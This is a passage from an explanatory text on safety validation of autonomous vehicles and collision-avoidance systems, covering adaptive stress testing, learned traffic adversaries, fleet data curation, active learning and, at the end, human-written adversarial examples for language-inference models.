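Many algorithms can choose the next disturbances. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, which recombine the best attempts so far, and surrogate models, which approximate the simulator, take little compute to run, and predict which disturbances are worth simulating. It also lists tree search and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward.

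The goal of the search matters at least as much as the algorithm. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search for any failure will usually find one, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, but engineers learn little from such a crash.

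### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) formulates this search as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The model consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Here the actions are the disturbances an adversary chooses, and the system under test is part of the environment that the adversary acts on. The state is everything in the simulator, including the system's internal state.

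The reward R has three cases:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance x before the end of the run, where p(x | s) is the probability of x in state s;
- R_E, a fixed bonus of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

The adversary tries to maximise the sum of these rewards over a run. The logarithms of the individual disturbances' probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Every run that ends in a failure gets the same bonus, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

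Suppose that a simulated run lasts five steps and that two walks lead a pedestrian into the path of the city car. In the first, he drifts towards the car at every step, and each movement has a probability of 0.1. In the second, he makes one sudden lunge, which has a probability of 0.001, and walks normally for the other four steps, each of which has a probability of 0.9. In a third walk, he moves normally throughout, and the car misses him by three metres.

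| Pedestrian's walk | Probability of the walk | Sum of natural logarithms | Total with R_E = 0 | Total with R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts at every step, crash | 0.00001 | −11.5 | −11.5 | 88.5 |
| Lunges once, crash | 0.00066 | −7.3 | −7.3 | 92.7 |
| Walks normally, missed by 3 metres | 0.59 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

The lunge scores higher than the drift because it is about 66 times as likely overall, even though it contains the least likely single movement. The gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large because, with no bonus, the normal walk would have the best total in the table and the search would settle on a run without a crash. The miss distance still helps early in the search, when the program has found no failures and has to pick out the promising runs.

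Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This bound applies only to individual sequences of disturbances, not to groups of similar ones. If a thousand different drifting walks each had a probability of 0.00001, drifting would cause a crash with a probability of 0.01, about 15 times that of the lunge, but the search would still return the lunge. The bound also requires the search to have found the most likely failure, and the paper acknowledges that it can get stuck on one that is only more likely than similar failures.

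The probabilities come from a model of the other actors, which engineers specify by hand or fit to data. If the model underestimates how often pedestrians lunge, the search will rank lunging pedestrians too low.

### Near-collisions between simulated aircraft

Lee and colleagues developed the method while helping to validate ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that, like VerticalCAS, advises pilots on climbing and descending. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system then in use on large aircraft. Lee and colleagues searched for simulations in which two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

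ACAS X came as a compiled program with no access to its internal state, so the adversary could not observe the state or set the disturbances directly. The adversary instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment and continue differently from there.

To choose among seeds, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried. At each branch, it usually picks the choice with the highest value of

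Q + c × √(ln N ÷ n),

where Q is the estimated total reward after that choice, N is the number of times the search has reached the branch, and n is the number of times it has made that choice there. The second term is large for choices that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much weight they get. From time to time, the search also adds a new seed to the branch.

The team ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18 of those situations. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per situation, it found them in 25 out of 100. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, random sampling found none. The team picked starting situations likely to lead to trouble and the search then made them worse, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

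In one group of failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react to the first warning. An instruction to climb could then send the lower aircraft up into the other. In some encounters with three aircraft, every aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb and who should descend, so all three followed the same vertical speed and stayed close together. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so its rediscovery was a useful check on the search method.

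### Comparing two versions of a system

Developers often want to know where a new software version does worse than the old one. Lee and colleagues' differential variant runs the system under test and a baseline in parallel simulators, using the same seeds for both. The adversary receives the bonus R_E when the system under test fails and loses the same amount when the baseline fails. It is also penalised for the miss distance of the system under test and rewarded for that of the baseline, and its total reward includes the log probabilities from both simulators. It therefore searches for plausible encounters in which the system under test fails but the baseline does not.

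Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They started from 2,700 situations and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision, and they came from only 10 starting situations. When the team searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, they found 39 such paths from 22 starting situations. They find it reassuring that the 39% higher count for TCAS agrees in direction with random-sampling studies in which ACAS X was safer. Starting situations are probably the better count, because paths from the same start can be close variations on one failure. TCAS failed in more than twice as many starting situations as ACAS X.

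The few cases in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS reveal a drawback of its later warnings. Warning pilots later reduces unnecessary alerts, but it sometimes leaves too little time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A comparison of average failure rates would not have shown this drawback.

### The pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving. A simulated car approached a crossing on an otherwise empty two-lane road at up to 25 mph. The adversary controlled the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the amount of noise in the car's measurements of them. The driving software was deliberately simple and ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

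Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. They measured how many simulator steps each method used.

| Starting situation | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep reinforcement learning | Best total reward, tree search | Best total reward, deep reinforcement learning | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
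| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

Deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did in the first and third situations, but 43% in the second, although the paper gives the figure as less than 1% without noting that exception. These percentages depend on multiplying the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second situation took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, compared with 800,000 for the neural network. The network did find a more likely collision than tree search in every situation, which was the goal.

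Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M) in place of the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, where M measures how far the disturbance lies from the expected one, roughly in standard deviations. This substitute can misjudge which failures are more likely. Under the normal distribution they assumed, three disturbances of one standard deviation each are about 20 times as likely as a single disturbance of three standard deviations between two steps with exactly the expected disturbance. The substitute gives the first sequence −2.1 and the second −1.4, so the search would rank the less likely sequence higher.

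The engineers learned how to improve the car only from the collision in the second situation. The car should have watched for people approaching the kerb instead of waiting until they stepped off it. In the other two situations, the pedestrians turned towards the car.

### Learned traffic adversaries

The pedestrian in these searches followed a very simple model in which he continued his current motion on average, with random deviations. More recent generators learn from recordings how traffic moves and then shift that behaviour towards danger. Stronger attacks tend to be less realistic. A program that optimises only for collisions may produce a car that spins on the spot or takes an impossible turn to hit its target.

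*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a generator that lets the user set the strength of the attack after training. SAGE starts from traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and generates many possible paths for one vehicle other than the car under test. A program checks each path against the map. During training, every path that stays on the road and respects its markings ranks above every path that does not. The acceptable paths are then ranked by their danger to the car under test, minus a penalty for unnatural driving.

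Nie and colleagues train two copies of the same model this way, one mainly for danger and the other mainly for realism. They then blend the copies' internal parameters θ:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_realistic + λ × θ_dangerous.

Moving λ from 0 to 1 makes the other vehicle more aggressive without further training. In one example, a car that keeps to its lane at a low setting cuts in sharply or brakes suddenly at a high one. Engineers can choose a high setting for severe tests or a lower one for realistic practice material.

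| Attacker | Collisions when the car replays its recorded path | Collisions when a trained program drives the car |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, attack weight 0 | 16% | 11% |
| SAGE, attack weight 0.5 | 50% | 14% |
| SAGE, attack weight 1 | 76% | 28% |
| CAT, an earlier generator | 95% | 30% |
| Fixed rules | 100% | 66% |

A car that replays a recording cannot brake or swerve to avoid the attacker, so the middle column mostly shows whether the attacker can hit a moving target. When the car could respond, SAGE's success rate at full strength fell by almost two thirds, from 76% to 28%. CAT's success rate was much higher than SAGE's against the replayed car (95%) but only slightly higher when the car could respond (30%). CAT's penalties for crossing road lines were several times as high as SAGE's in both cases.

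The map rule determines which paths SAGE learns to prefer, but it does not prevent SAGE from generating others. Nie and colleagues report that nearly 90% of the generated paths complied during training. Even a fully compliant path may leave the car under test no way to avoid a crash, because the rule applies only to the attacker's path.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScenGE, which uses a language model to add a threat to a harmless driving scene. The model receives the scene and relevant entries from a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 common situations that precede crashes. It then writes the threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, as code for the driving simulator CARLA. A second program picks the background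 vehicles that most influence the encounter and adjusts their paths so that they crowd the car under test or block its view, with a penalty for jerky movement.

ScenGE's scenarios ended in a collision 82.0% of the time, averaged over eight types of traffic situation and three learned drivers. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 31.96%, but this is the difference in percentage points from the average of five earlier methods. The best of those methods reached 75.1%, which is 6.9 points lower than ScenGE. In the final test, the background vehicles follow fixed scripts and cannot react to the car under test, so some of the collisions might not happen if those vehicles could brake in response.

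### Waymo's World Model

SAGE and ScenGE mostly change how the actors move, while the Waymo World Model generates what the car's sensors would record. Waymo (2026) announced the model on 6 February, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive video worlds, to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers.

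Engineers can control a generated scene in three ways. They can specify how the car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had kept going instead of yielding. They can place other road users, alter the road layout and set the traffic lights. They can also describe changes in words, such as fog or nightfall, or ask for an invented scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a drive out of a raging fire and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with matching lidar data.

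Waymo says the model can depict events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, because Genie 3 learned from a vast and varied collection of videos. Waymo also says that the scene stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the route of the original recording, whereas methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene fail there. That would make the model suitable for closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it sees next.

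Waymo published example scenes with these claims, but no measurements. It did not say how closely the generated lidar data match real data, or how often a failure in a generated scene also occurs on the road. One example shows a suburban street under standing flood water, but Waymo did not say how the car performed in that scene. The drive onto a flooded road that led to Waymo's recall happened about ten weeks later.

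The announcement also doesn't describe an automatic search for failures. The World Model can run a requested scene, but an engineer or another program still has to choose which of the many possible scenes to request.

### Crashes that no car could avoid

An avoidable failure is one that a competent system could have prevented in the same scenario. Searches for collisions also return many unavoidable ones, such as a pedestrian running into a stationary car. But developers can't ignore everything other people do wrong. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue that a car should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by others, and that the ODD should include this misbehaviour. The car is at fault if it can't cope with misbehaviour within that limit, and anything worse is outside the ODD. Zhang and colleagues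 admit that the boundary is vague, because they know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

One remedy is to reward the search for finding collisions in which the car is at fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) judged fault by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for when a car must brake and how hard. They counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in most of the collisions they recorded. With the modified reward, it had broken the rules at some point in all of them, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise made the car fail to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

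The verdict depends on what the rules expect of the car. For an obstacle standing in the lane, the safe distance is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b,

where v is the car's speed, ρ is its response time, a is the most it may accelerate before it responds and b is how hard it must then brake. Corso and colleagues set ρ to zero because their simulated car reacted instantly. With their other values, a car at 25 mph has a safe distance of 9.1 metres. A response time of half a second raises it to 15.6 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and stops 12 metres ahead. A car that reacts instantly can stop in time, so a collision would be its fault, while one that needs half a second can follow the rules and still hit him.

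The rules also apply only when a collision is already close. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing the pedestrian at the kerb, but under the rules, a car would not be at fault for failing to do so.

Developers can also require a scenario to be solvable, which means that some combination of braking and steering would have avoided the crash. A planning program can search for such a combination, and if it finds none, the developers discard the scenario or have the generator produce a milder version. The planner must use only information that a driver could have had at the time. If its input includes the future path of a child who runs out from behind a truck, it can avoid a crash that no real driver could have foreseen.

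The differential search includes a similar check, because it returns only encounters that the baseline handled without failing. The baseline's success is good but not conclusive evidence that the failure was avoidable. Once the two systems behave differently, the same seeds can produce different disturbances, so the baseline may have faced an easier encounter from then on.

### The same failure over and over

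A search that rewards only the most likely failure can keep returning the same kind. Corso and colleagues ran such a search with two cars and two pedestrians to find 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. This kind of failure is of little use to engineers, and the 24 repeats add almost nothing.

Corso and colleagues then added a reward bonus for failures that differed from those already found. They divided every path into the same number of segments and made the bonus grow with the distance between the average positions in matching segments.

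| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With the diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the same number of search iterations, the program now found cars that braked too little and cars that followed too closely. Pedestrians still caused most of the failures, because this experiment did not include the blame term. Corso and colleagues left combining the two for later work.

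Distance between paths is only a proxy for a difference in cause. A car that overlooks pedestrians in dark clothing could hit them at ten places on a crossing, and the bonus would count these as ten different failures. Two nearly identical paths could also come from different faults, one in the camera software and the other in the brakes. Engineers therefore still have to sort the failures by cause, as Lee and colleagues did by hand for the aircraft. Starting from many different situations, or fixing the first failure before searching again, also adds some variety.

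### Failures caused by the simulator

A simulator models some things incorrectly, and a search for failures tends to find these errors. If the simulated tyres lose grip too easily at one speed, cars will crash at that speed in the simulation, and the search program will keep testing it. Random sampling would hit the same error only as often as it drew that speed.

The aircraft study contains a milder example. In some near-collisions, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Real pilots receive an alert about nearby traffic before the system tells them to manoeuvre, so they are less likely to make this mistake. The simulator left out the effect of these alerts, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the failures were even rarer than their model predicted. They also questioned whether the aircraft in one encounter could have reached their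 starting positions.

Developers can replay a failure found in one simulator in a second one. If it recurs, it is less likely to come from an error specific to the first simulator, although both may share a mistake, such as making pedestrians too easy to see. Liu and colleagues report that ScenGE's scenarios also work in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, and that tests with a real vehicle and a survey of human drivers confirmed that the scenarios were plausible and dangerous.

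Testing on a track removes doubts about tyres, brakes and sensors, but engineers can stage only a few scenarios there and have to use dummies in place of people. Real driving logs can show whether a situation like the simulated one has occurred and how the car behaved. Scenes that are hard to record, such as those with an elephant or a tornado, are also harder to check because there may be no log to compare them with.

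Replaying the failures that a search finds can expose those that would not happen on the road, but it cannot reveal real failures that the simulator does not reproduce, because the search never returns them.

### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, either none exists or the search missed it. Lee and colleagues make this point about the 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters in which the search found no near-collision.

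Koren and Kochenderfer's results show how easily a search can miss failures. Tree search found collisions from the centres of 21 of their 32 cells, while one of their neural networks found collisions from 30. Tree search therefore missed possible collisions in at least nine starting situations, in a toy problem with one car, one pedestrian and an empty road. Tree search would eventually find the best path if it ran forever, but that doesn't help in deciding whether to stop after 2,000 simulations.

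Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, either by checking every possible state of a mathematical model or by deriving a proof. Lee and colleagues note that these methods are hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or verify only part of the system. The proof then applies to the simplified model. Even a perfect search is similarly limited to what the simulator includes. If the city car's simulator has no smoke, the search cannot reveal that the car is unable to detect a pedestrian through smoke.

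## Collecting hazardous examples from operation, staged events and people

A large fleet of vehicles will eventually record smoke drifting across a street, even if no one has simulated it. But developers cannot upload or label everything a fleet records, so they need rules for choosing the few recordings worth keeping. If the fleet has recorded too few examples of an event, they can stage it. Developers of language models can also pay people to write inputs that make the model fail.

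### From a trigger to a retrained model

Collection from a fleet starts with a trigger, a rule that marks a moment of driving as worth keeping. Some triggers run on the car and determine what it uploads, while others run over stored logs. Kognic's *Scaling curation for fleet data*, a company blog post, gives hard braking and heavy steering as typical triggers on the vehicle. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) listed the methods his AI team at Tesla uses: explicit triggers, small neural networks that each detect one kind of scenario, and a constant comparison of what the driving model predicted with what happened. The comparison doesn't require anyone to name the scenario beforehand, so it could catch one that nobody had thought of, such as smoke.

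A trigger may produce only a few smoke recordings, so engineers next search their stored data for similar ones. A neural network turns each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar clips get similar lists. The search then returns the clips whose lists are closest to the example's. AWS News' *Building an End-to-End Physical AI Data Pipeline for Autonomous Vehicle 3.0* (2026) outlines a design by Amazon's cloud business and the chip company NVIDIA in which NVIDIA's software also writes captions for the video. The search can return the wrong clips when the network gives similar embeddings to clips that differ in the hazard, such as two clips of the same street, one with smoke and one without.

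The search can also fail because the data contain no relevant examples. Voxel51's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving* describes SearchAD, a 2026 dataset with 90 rare object categories drawn from 11 existing driving datasets. The rarest categories appear in only one or two of those 11 datasets.

Software then labels most of the retrieved clips, people label or check the rest, and the developers add them to the training data. Without such additions, training does little to correct rare failures because, as Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail* explains, a failure that occurs with probability p contributes only in proportion to p to the average error that training tries to reduce. If smoke makes up 1 in 100,000 frames and the developers raise its share to 1 in 1,000, its weight in that average grows a hundredfold. However, Scale AI quotes Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov as warning that a car "never leaves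 the parking lot" if its training puts too much emphasis on rare cases.

After retraining and testing, the loop can start again with a better trigger. The labelled smoke clips are enough to train a small smoke detector, which can run on the cars and trigger uploads of more smoke clips. The detector will mostly find smoke similar to its training examples, so the cars may still fail to record a dust storm.

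### Waymo's version of the loop

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), a program called the Critic examines the millions of miles the company's cars drive each week and flags undesirable driving. Riders and local residents also report problems. Waymo then labels the relevant data automatically, retrains its models, tests them in simulation and puts them through a safety review.

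Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes generating a better response to an event the car handled wrongly, a step that the later account leaves out. Waymo trains on that response because the recording shows the car making the mistake. The Critic then checks in simulation whether the new version has fixed the problem.

Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". That risk may remain even with a good Critic, because the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model classifies a closed lane as open, the car may drive into it, the Critic may not flag the error and the simulator may reproduce it. Reports from riders and residents are a more independent check, but they cover only errors that someone noticed.

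The accounts from Waymo and Tesla are unaudited, and neither includes the most important figure, which is how many failures the triggers miss. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* calls for the same caution. The company says it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles and has built a search engine, Meteor, that starts from a hypothesis about what is going wrong. A large fleet records more rare events, but its size doesn't show how well the company finds them.

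### How selection rules miss failures

Suppose a detector gives the probability p that an image contains a pedestrian. The simplest rule selects images where the detector is uncertain, as measured by the entropy

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. A second rule trains several detectors on the same data from different random starting points and selects images on which they disagree. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of their average probability minus the average of their separate entropies.

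| Pedestrian probability from two detectors | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, both detectors are uncertain, perhaps because the image is blurred. The second row is more promising because one detector has learned something the other has not. The third row could show a pedestrian hidden by smoke whom both detectors confidently miss. Neither rule would select that image, and detectors trained on the same data often miss the same objects.

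A safety driver can take control from the software however confident the model is. But drivers also take over out of impatience or discomfort, and they let the car continue when they haven't noticed a danger. A takeover also cuts the event short, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done. Robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel produce no takeovers of this kind.

More seriously, near-miss triggers can fail to record the software's worst errors. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake for her, so a hard-braking trigger won't record the event. A distance trigger has the same problem if it relies on the car's own detections. Tesla's comparison of predictions with outcomes catches the error when a human driver brakes for the pedestrian, but not when the driver overlooks her too. It will also flag many harmless differences, because two competent drivers often pass the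 same parked van differently.

### A comparison with random selection

Active learning means using the current model to help choose which data people label next. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, tested it at NVIDIA on 847,000 training images of roads, with another 33,000 for testing. They trained six detectors on 100,000 random images and used them to score the rest. For each selection rule they tested, they added the 200,000 images it selected and trained a new detector on all 300,000. The images were already labeled for cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic signs and traffic lights, but the team withheld each image's labels until it was selected.

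| Selection rule | Accuracy score | Labelled objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.36 | 3.70 million |
| Entropy, average over the image | 73.53 | 6.82 million |
| Entropy, highest point in the image | 75.21 | 5.30 million |
| Disagreement, highest point in the image | 75.30 | 4.77 million |
| Entropy of the detected objects, added up | 75.71 | 7.11 million |

The accuracy score is a precision measure averaged over objects of several sizes. Choosing the images with the most disagreement scored almost two points higher than choosing at random. When the team chose the images with the least disagreement, the score fell to 68.01, so the choice of images affects accuracy.

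Although the number of images was equal, the gain required more labelling. Selecting by disagreement favoured crowded images, which contained 29% more objects to label than the random ones, and selecting by the summed entropy of detected objects nearly doubled the labelling. The extra labels can't explain the whole gain, because selecting by average entropy also required far more labels and scored hardly better than random selection. Still, the advantage would probably have been smaller with equal amounts of labelling.

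Selecting images by score alone also tends to pick consecutive frames of the same video, since they look alike and get similar scores. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 selected images, choosing the highest-scoring images gave a result of 70.38, compared with 69.70 for random selection. A rule that combined a high score with distance from the images already chosen reached 71.22.

The score is also an average over five common classes, which can hide failures on rare objects. Results are hard to compare across studies too, because researchers test their methods in different ways, as *ALBench* (2022), a framework for evaluating active learning in object detection, notes. It adds that academic datasets have already had much of their noise removed. One of Haussmann and colleagues' experiments is unusual because it selected from 2 million images straight from the road.

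### Rare, hard and mislabelled examples

A detector can fail on an object because its training data contained few like it, or because the image doesn't show enough. More data should help with an oddly shaped lorry, but it won't reveal what a blurred shape at the end of the street is. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) call the first kind of example rare and the second hard. They looked for ways to find rare examples without filling the dataset with hard ones.

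Their first method measures how unusual an object looks to the detector. It takes the numbers that the detector computes internally for each object it finds, written x, and fits a normalizing flow to them. This is a reversible function f that turns the complicated distribution of x into a simple bell-shaped distribution of z = f(x). The probability density of x is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|,

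where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The lower the density, the rarer the object. Their second method looks for disagreement among five detectors but discards any object with 200 or fewer lidar points or at a distance of 50 metres or more, as these are likely to be merely hard.

Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 20-second scenes. They kept the labels for a random tenth of the training scenes and hid the rest. Each method could then select 1,268 tracks for labelling, where a track is one object followed through a scene. Vehicles longer, wider or taller than 7 metres stood in for rare objects.

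| Method | Share of the 1,268 tracks showing large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.60% |
| Disagreement among detectors | 13.72% |
| Disagreement, hard examples removed | 24.61% |
| Low density | 30.60% |
| Low density, hard examples removed | 31.86% |

Removing the hard examples raised the number of large-vehicle tracks among the disagreements from 174 to 312. Software labelled the tracks that people had not labelled, and after retraining, average precision on large vehicles was 30.97% higher than without the selected tracks. Choosing tracks on which the detector was wrong or unsure did not help, even with the true labels available to identify them. Many of those tracks were hard, and the detector learned little from them.

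The result is encouraging, but a vehicle type that makes up 2.6% of a random sample is far more common than a 1-in-100,000 condition. The density method also scores only objects that the detector has found, so it can't select a pedestrian the detector missed.

Developers shouldn't ignore a hazard just because it is hard to detect. A child half hidden behind a van returns few lidar points, and more labels won't make her more visible, but the car still has to avoid her. Such cases may need a better sensor or a lower speed, so developers should keep a record of the hard examples even if they leave them out of the training data.

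A search for rare examples can also find labelling errors. When Jiang and colleagues ranked labelled objects by rarity, the top of the list included a motorcycle under a trailer and several large vehicles, but also boxes that annotators had drawn incorrectly. Wrong boxes look unusual for the same reason that strange vehicles do, so unless someone checks them, the search will concentrate labelling errors in the new data. In the Waymo procedure, a person first confirms that the object exists and then labels its whole track.

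### A public dataset of unusual driving

Newer collections use language models as well as rules. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 segments from driving logs, each 20 seconds long, with views from eight cameras. (They give the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of that length come to more than 22.)

The team sorted driving logs into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists and debris, and wrote criteria for what made a case unusual. Unusual cases included a cyclist losing control nearby, a car cutting in aggressively from the next lane, and glass or a large box in the road. Software had already labelled the objects, their movements and the map, so a program could check many of the criteria. For one category, the team used Google's Gemini model to search the logs for particular unusual objects.

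In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles in that time. Each kind of event is rarer than this combined figure, but the dataset as a whole consists more of awkward moments than of disasters a driver might meet once in a lifetime.

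People accepted 30% of the selected cases, but this figure does not measure how many unusual cases remain in the 99.9% of driving that the search discarded. To show that the rate of such cases in the discarded driving is below 0.03%, reviewers would have to watch about 10,000 independent, randomly chosen miles of it without finding an unusual case, according to the 3/n rule.

Xu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes in several public datasets from 0 to 100. Their dataset scored highest, with an average of about 93 for its rarest tenth. But the model rated the scenes from front-camera images, without data on how often they occur, and a scene that looks strange may be common in a particular city. A Gemini model had also helped choose some of the dataset's segments.

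The selection method leaves gaps. An object that the labelling software missed can't meet a selection criterion, and human reviewers will tend to discard a scene that looks ordinary to them even if a network would misread it. In the validation set, raters scored three possible paths for the car in each segment, and the team made sure that at least one was acceptable. This is sensible for testing because it limits the set to avoidable failures, but it excludes scenes where the car has no good option. Most of the data also come from three cities, and the dataset is deliberately unrepresentative.

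Motional, a driverless car developer, has published a similar collection called nuReasoning, with 20,000 unusual clips from its fleet that people and models checked. Dashcam owners record many more such events, but usually with a single camera, while driving models need views all around the car. Liu et al. (2026) built OpenLongTail to generate driving data from dashcam videos, though anything in the generated views that the dashcam didn't record is simulated.

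### Staging the event

Developers can also collect data in places where the conditions they need occur. In *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training*, Gadd and Martini describe driving a Range Rover for thousands of kilometres at five kinds of site in England and Scotland. They chose rough tracks on two country estates, the New Forest for its roaming horses and cattle, the Oxford ring road for speeds of up to 70 mph, and London for its crowded streets. In London, a driving instructor explained every driving decision aloud, providing an unusual kind of label for the recordings. With this sort of targeted collection, developers can choose the place and some of the conditions but don't control which events occur.

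On a closed track or with hired actors, engineers can control the events too. To record a person in smoke, they could use a smoke machine and vary the actor's clothing (dark or light), distance (10, 20 or 30 metres) and the direction of the sun (in front or behind). Ten recordings of each combination would give 120, perhaps in a few days. If such encounters happen once in 280 hours of ordinary driving, a single car would need more than 33,000 hours to record 120 of them. The engineers also know exactly where the actor stood, which is hard to establish afterwards for a person recorded in real smoke.

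The 120 recordings share one smoke machine, one stretch of road and a few actors, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 independent encounters. New sites, vehicles or groups of people would make the data more useful, but each one adds to the cost.

The risk to people depends on what the recording is for. If the aim is to teach a detector what someone looks like in smoke, an actor can stand safely at the kerb while a person drives slowly past. Recording how the car reacts when someone runs in front of it still requires a dummy. Staging is therefore better suited to recording what people look like than to recording close encounters at speed.

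Elluswamy says that the rare scenes Tesla's triggers catch are hard to stage because every vehicle would need the right position and speed. Waymo goes further, claiming that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a driver on board can replace the experience of driverless operation. Both companies have large fleets and an interest in making these claims, though it is plausible that close encounters are hard to stage. Waymo nonetheless arranged a session in Austin to record school buses.

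Staged events also differ from natural ones in ways that a network may learn. Actors know what is about to happen and step out on cue, and a test track has no litter, parked bicycles or bystanders. If every smoke recording comes from the same track, the network may learn to recognise the track instead of a person in smoke. Recording the same place without smoke, and smoke without a person, makes this shortcut less useful. Engineers would still need some natural recordings to check whether these extra recordings worked.

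### People who try to make a language model fail

A person can write a dangerous input for a language model in a few minutes. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) made this a repeatable procedure. The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies a statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short passage. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A writer added the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it "neither".

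In each round, a paid writer received a passage and a target label, and wrote a statement that fitted the label but that the model might misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model got a statement wrong, two other people checked the label, with a third to break a tie. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected data, including the statements the old model had classified correctly, and began the next round. The test sets contained only statements that the model had misclassified and whose labels the checkers had confirmed.

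| Round | Model attacked | Average attempts per passage | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 3.4 | 29.68% | 18.33% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, after training on round 1 | 6.4 | 16.59% | 8.07% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, after training on rounds 1 and 2 | 6.4 | 17.47% | 8.60% |

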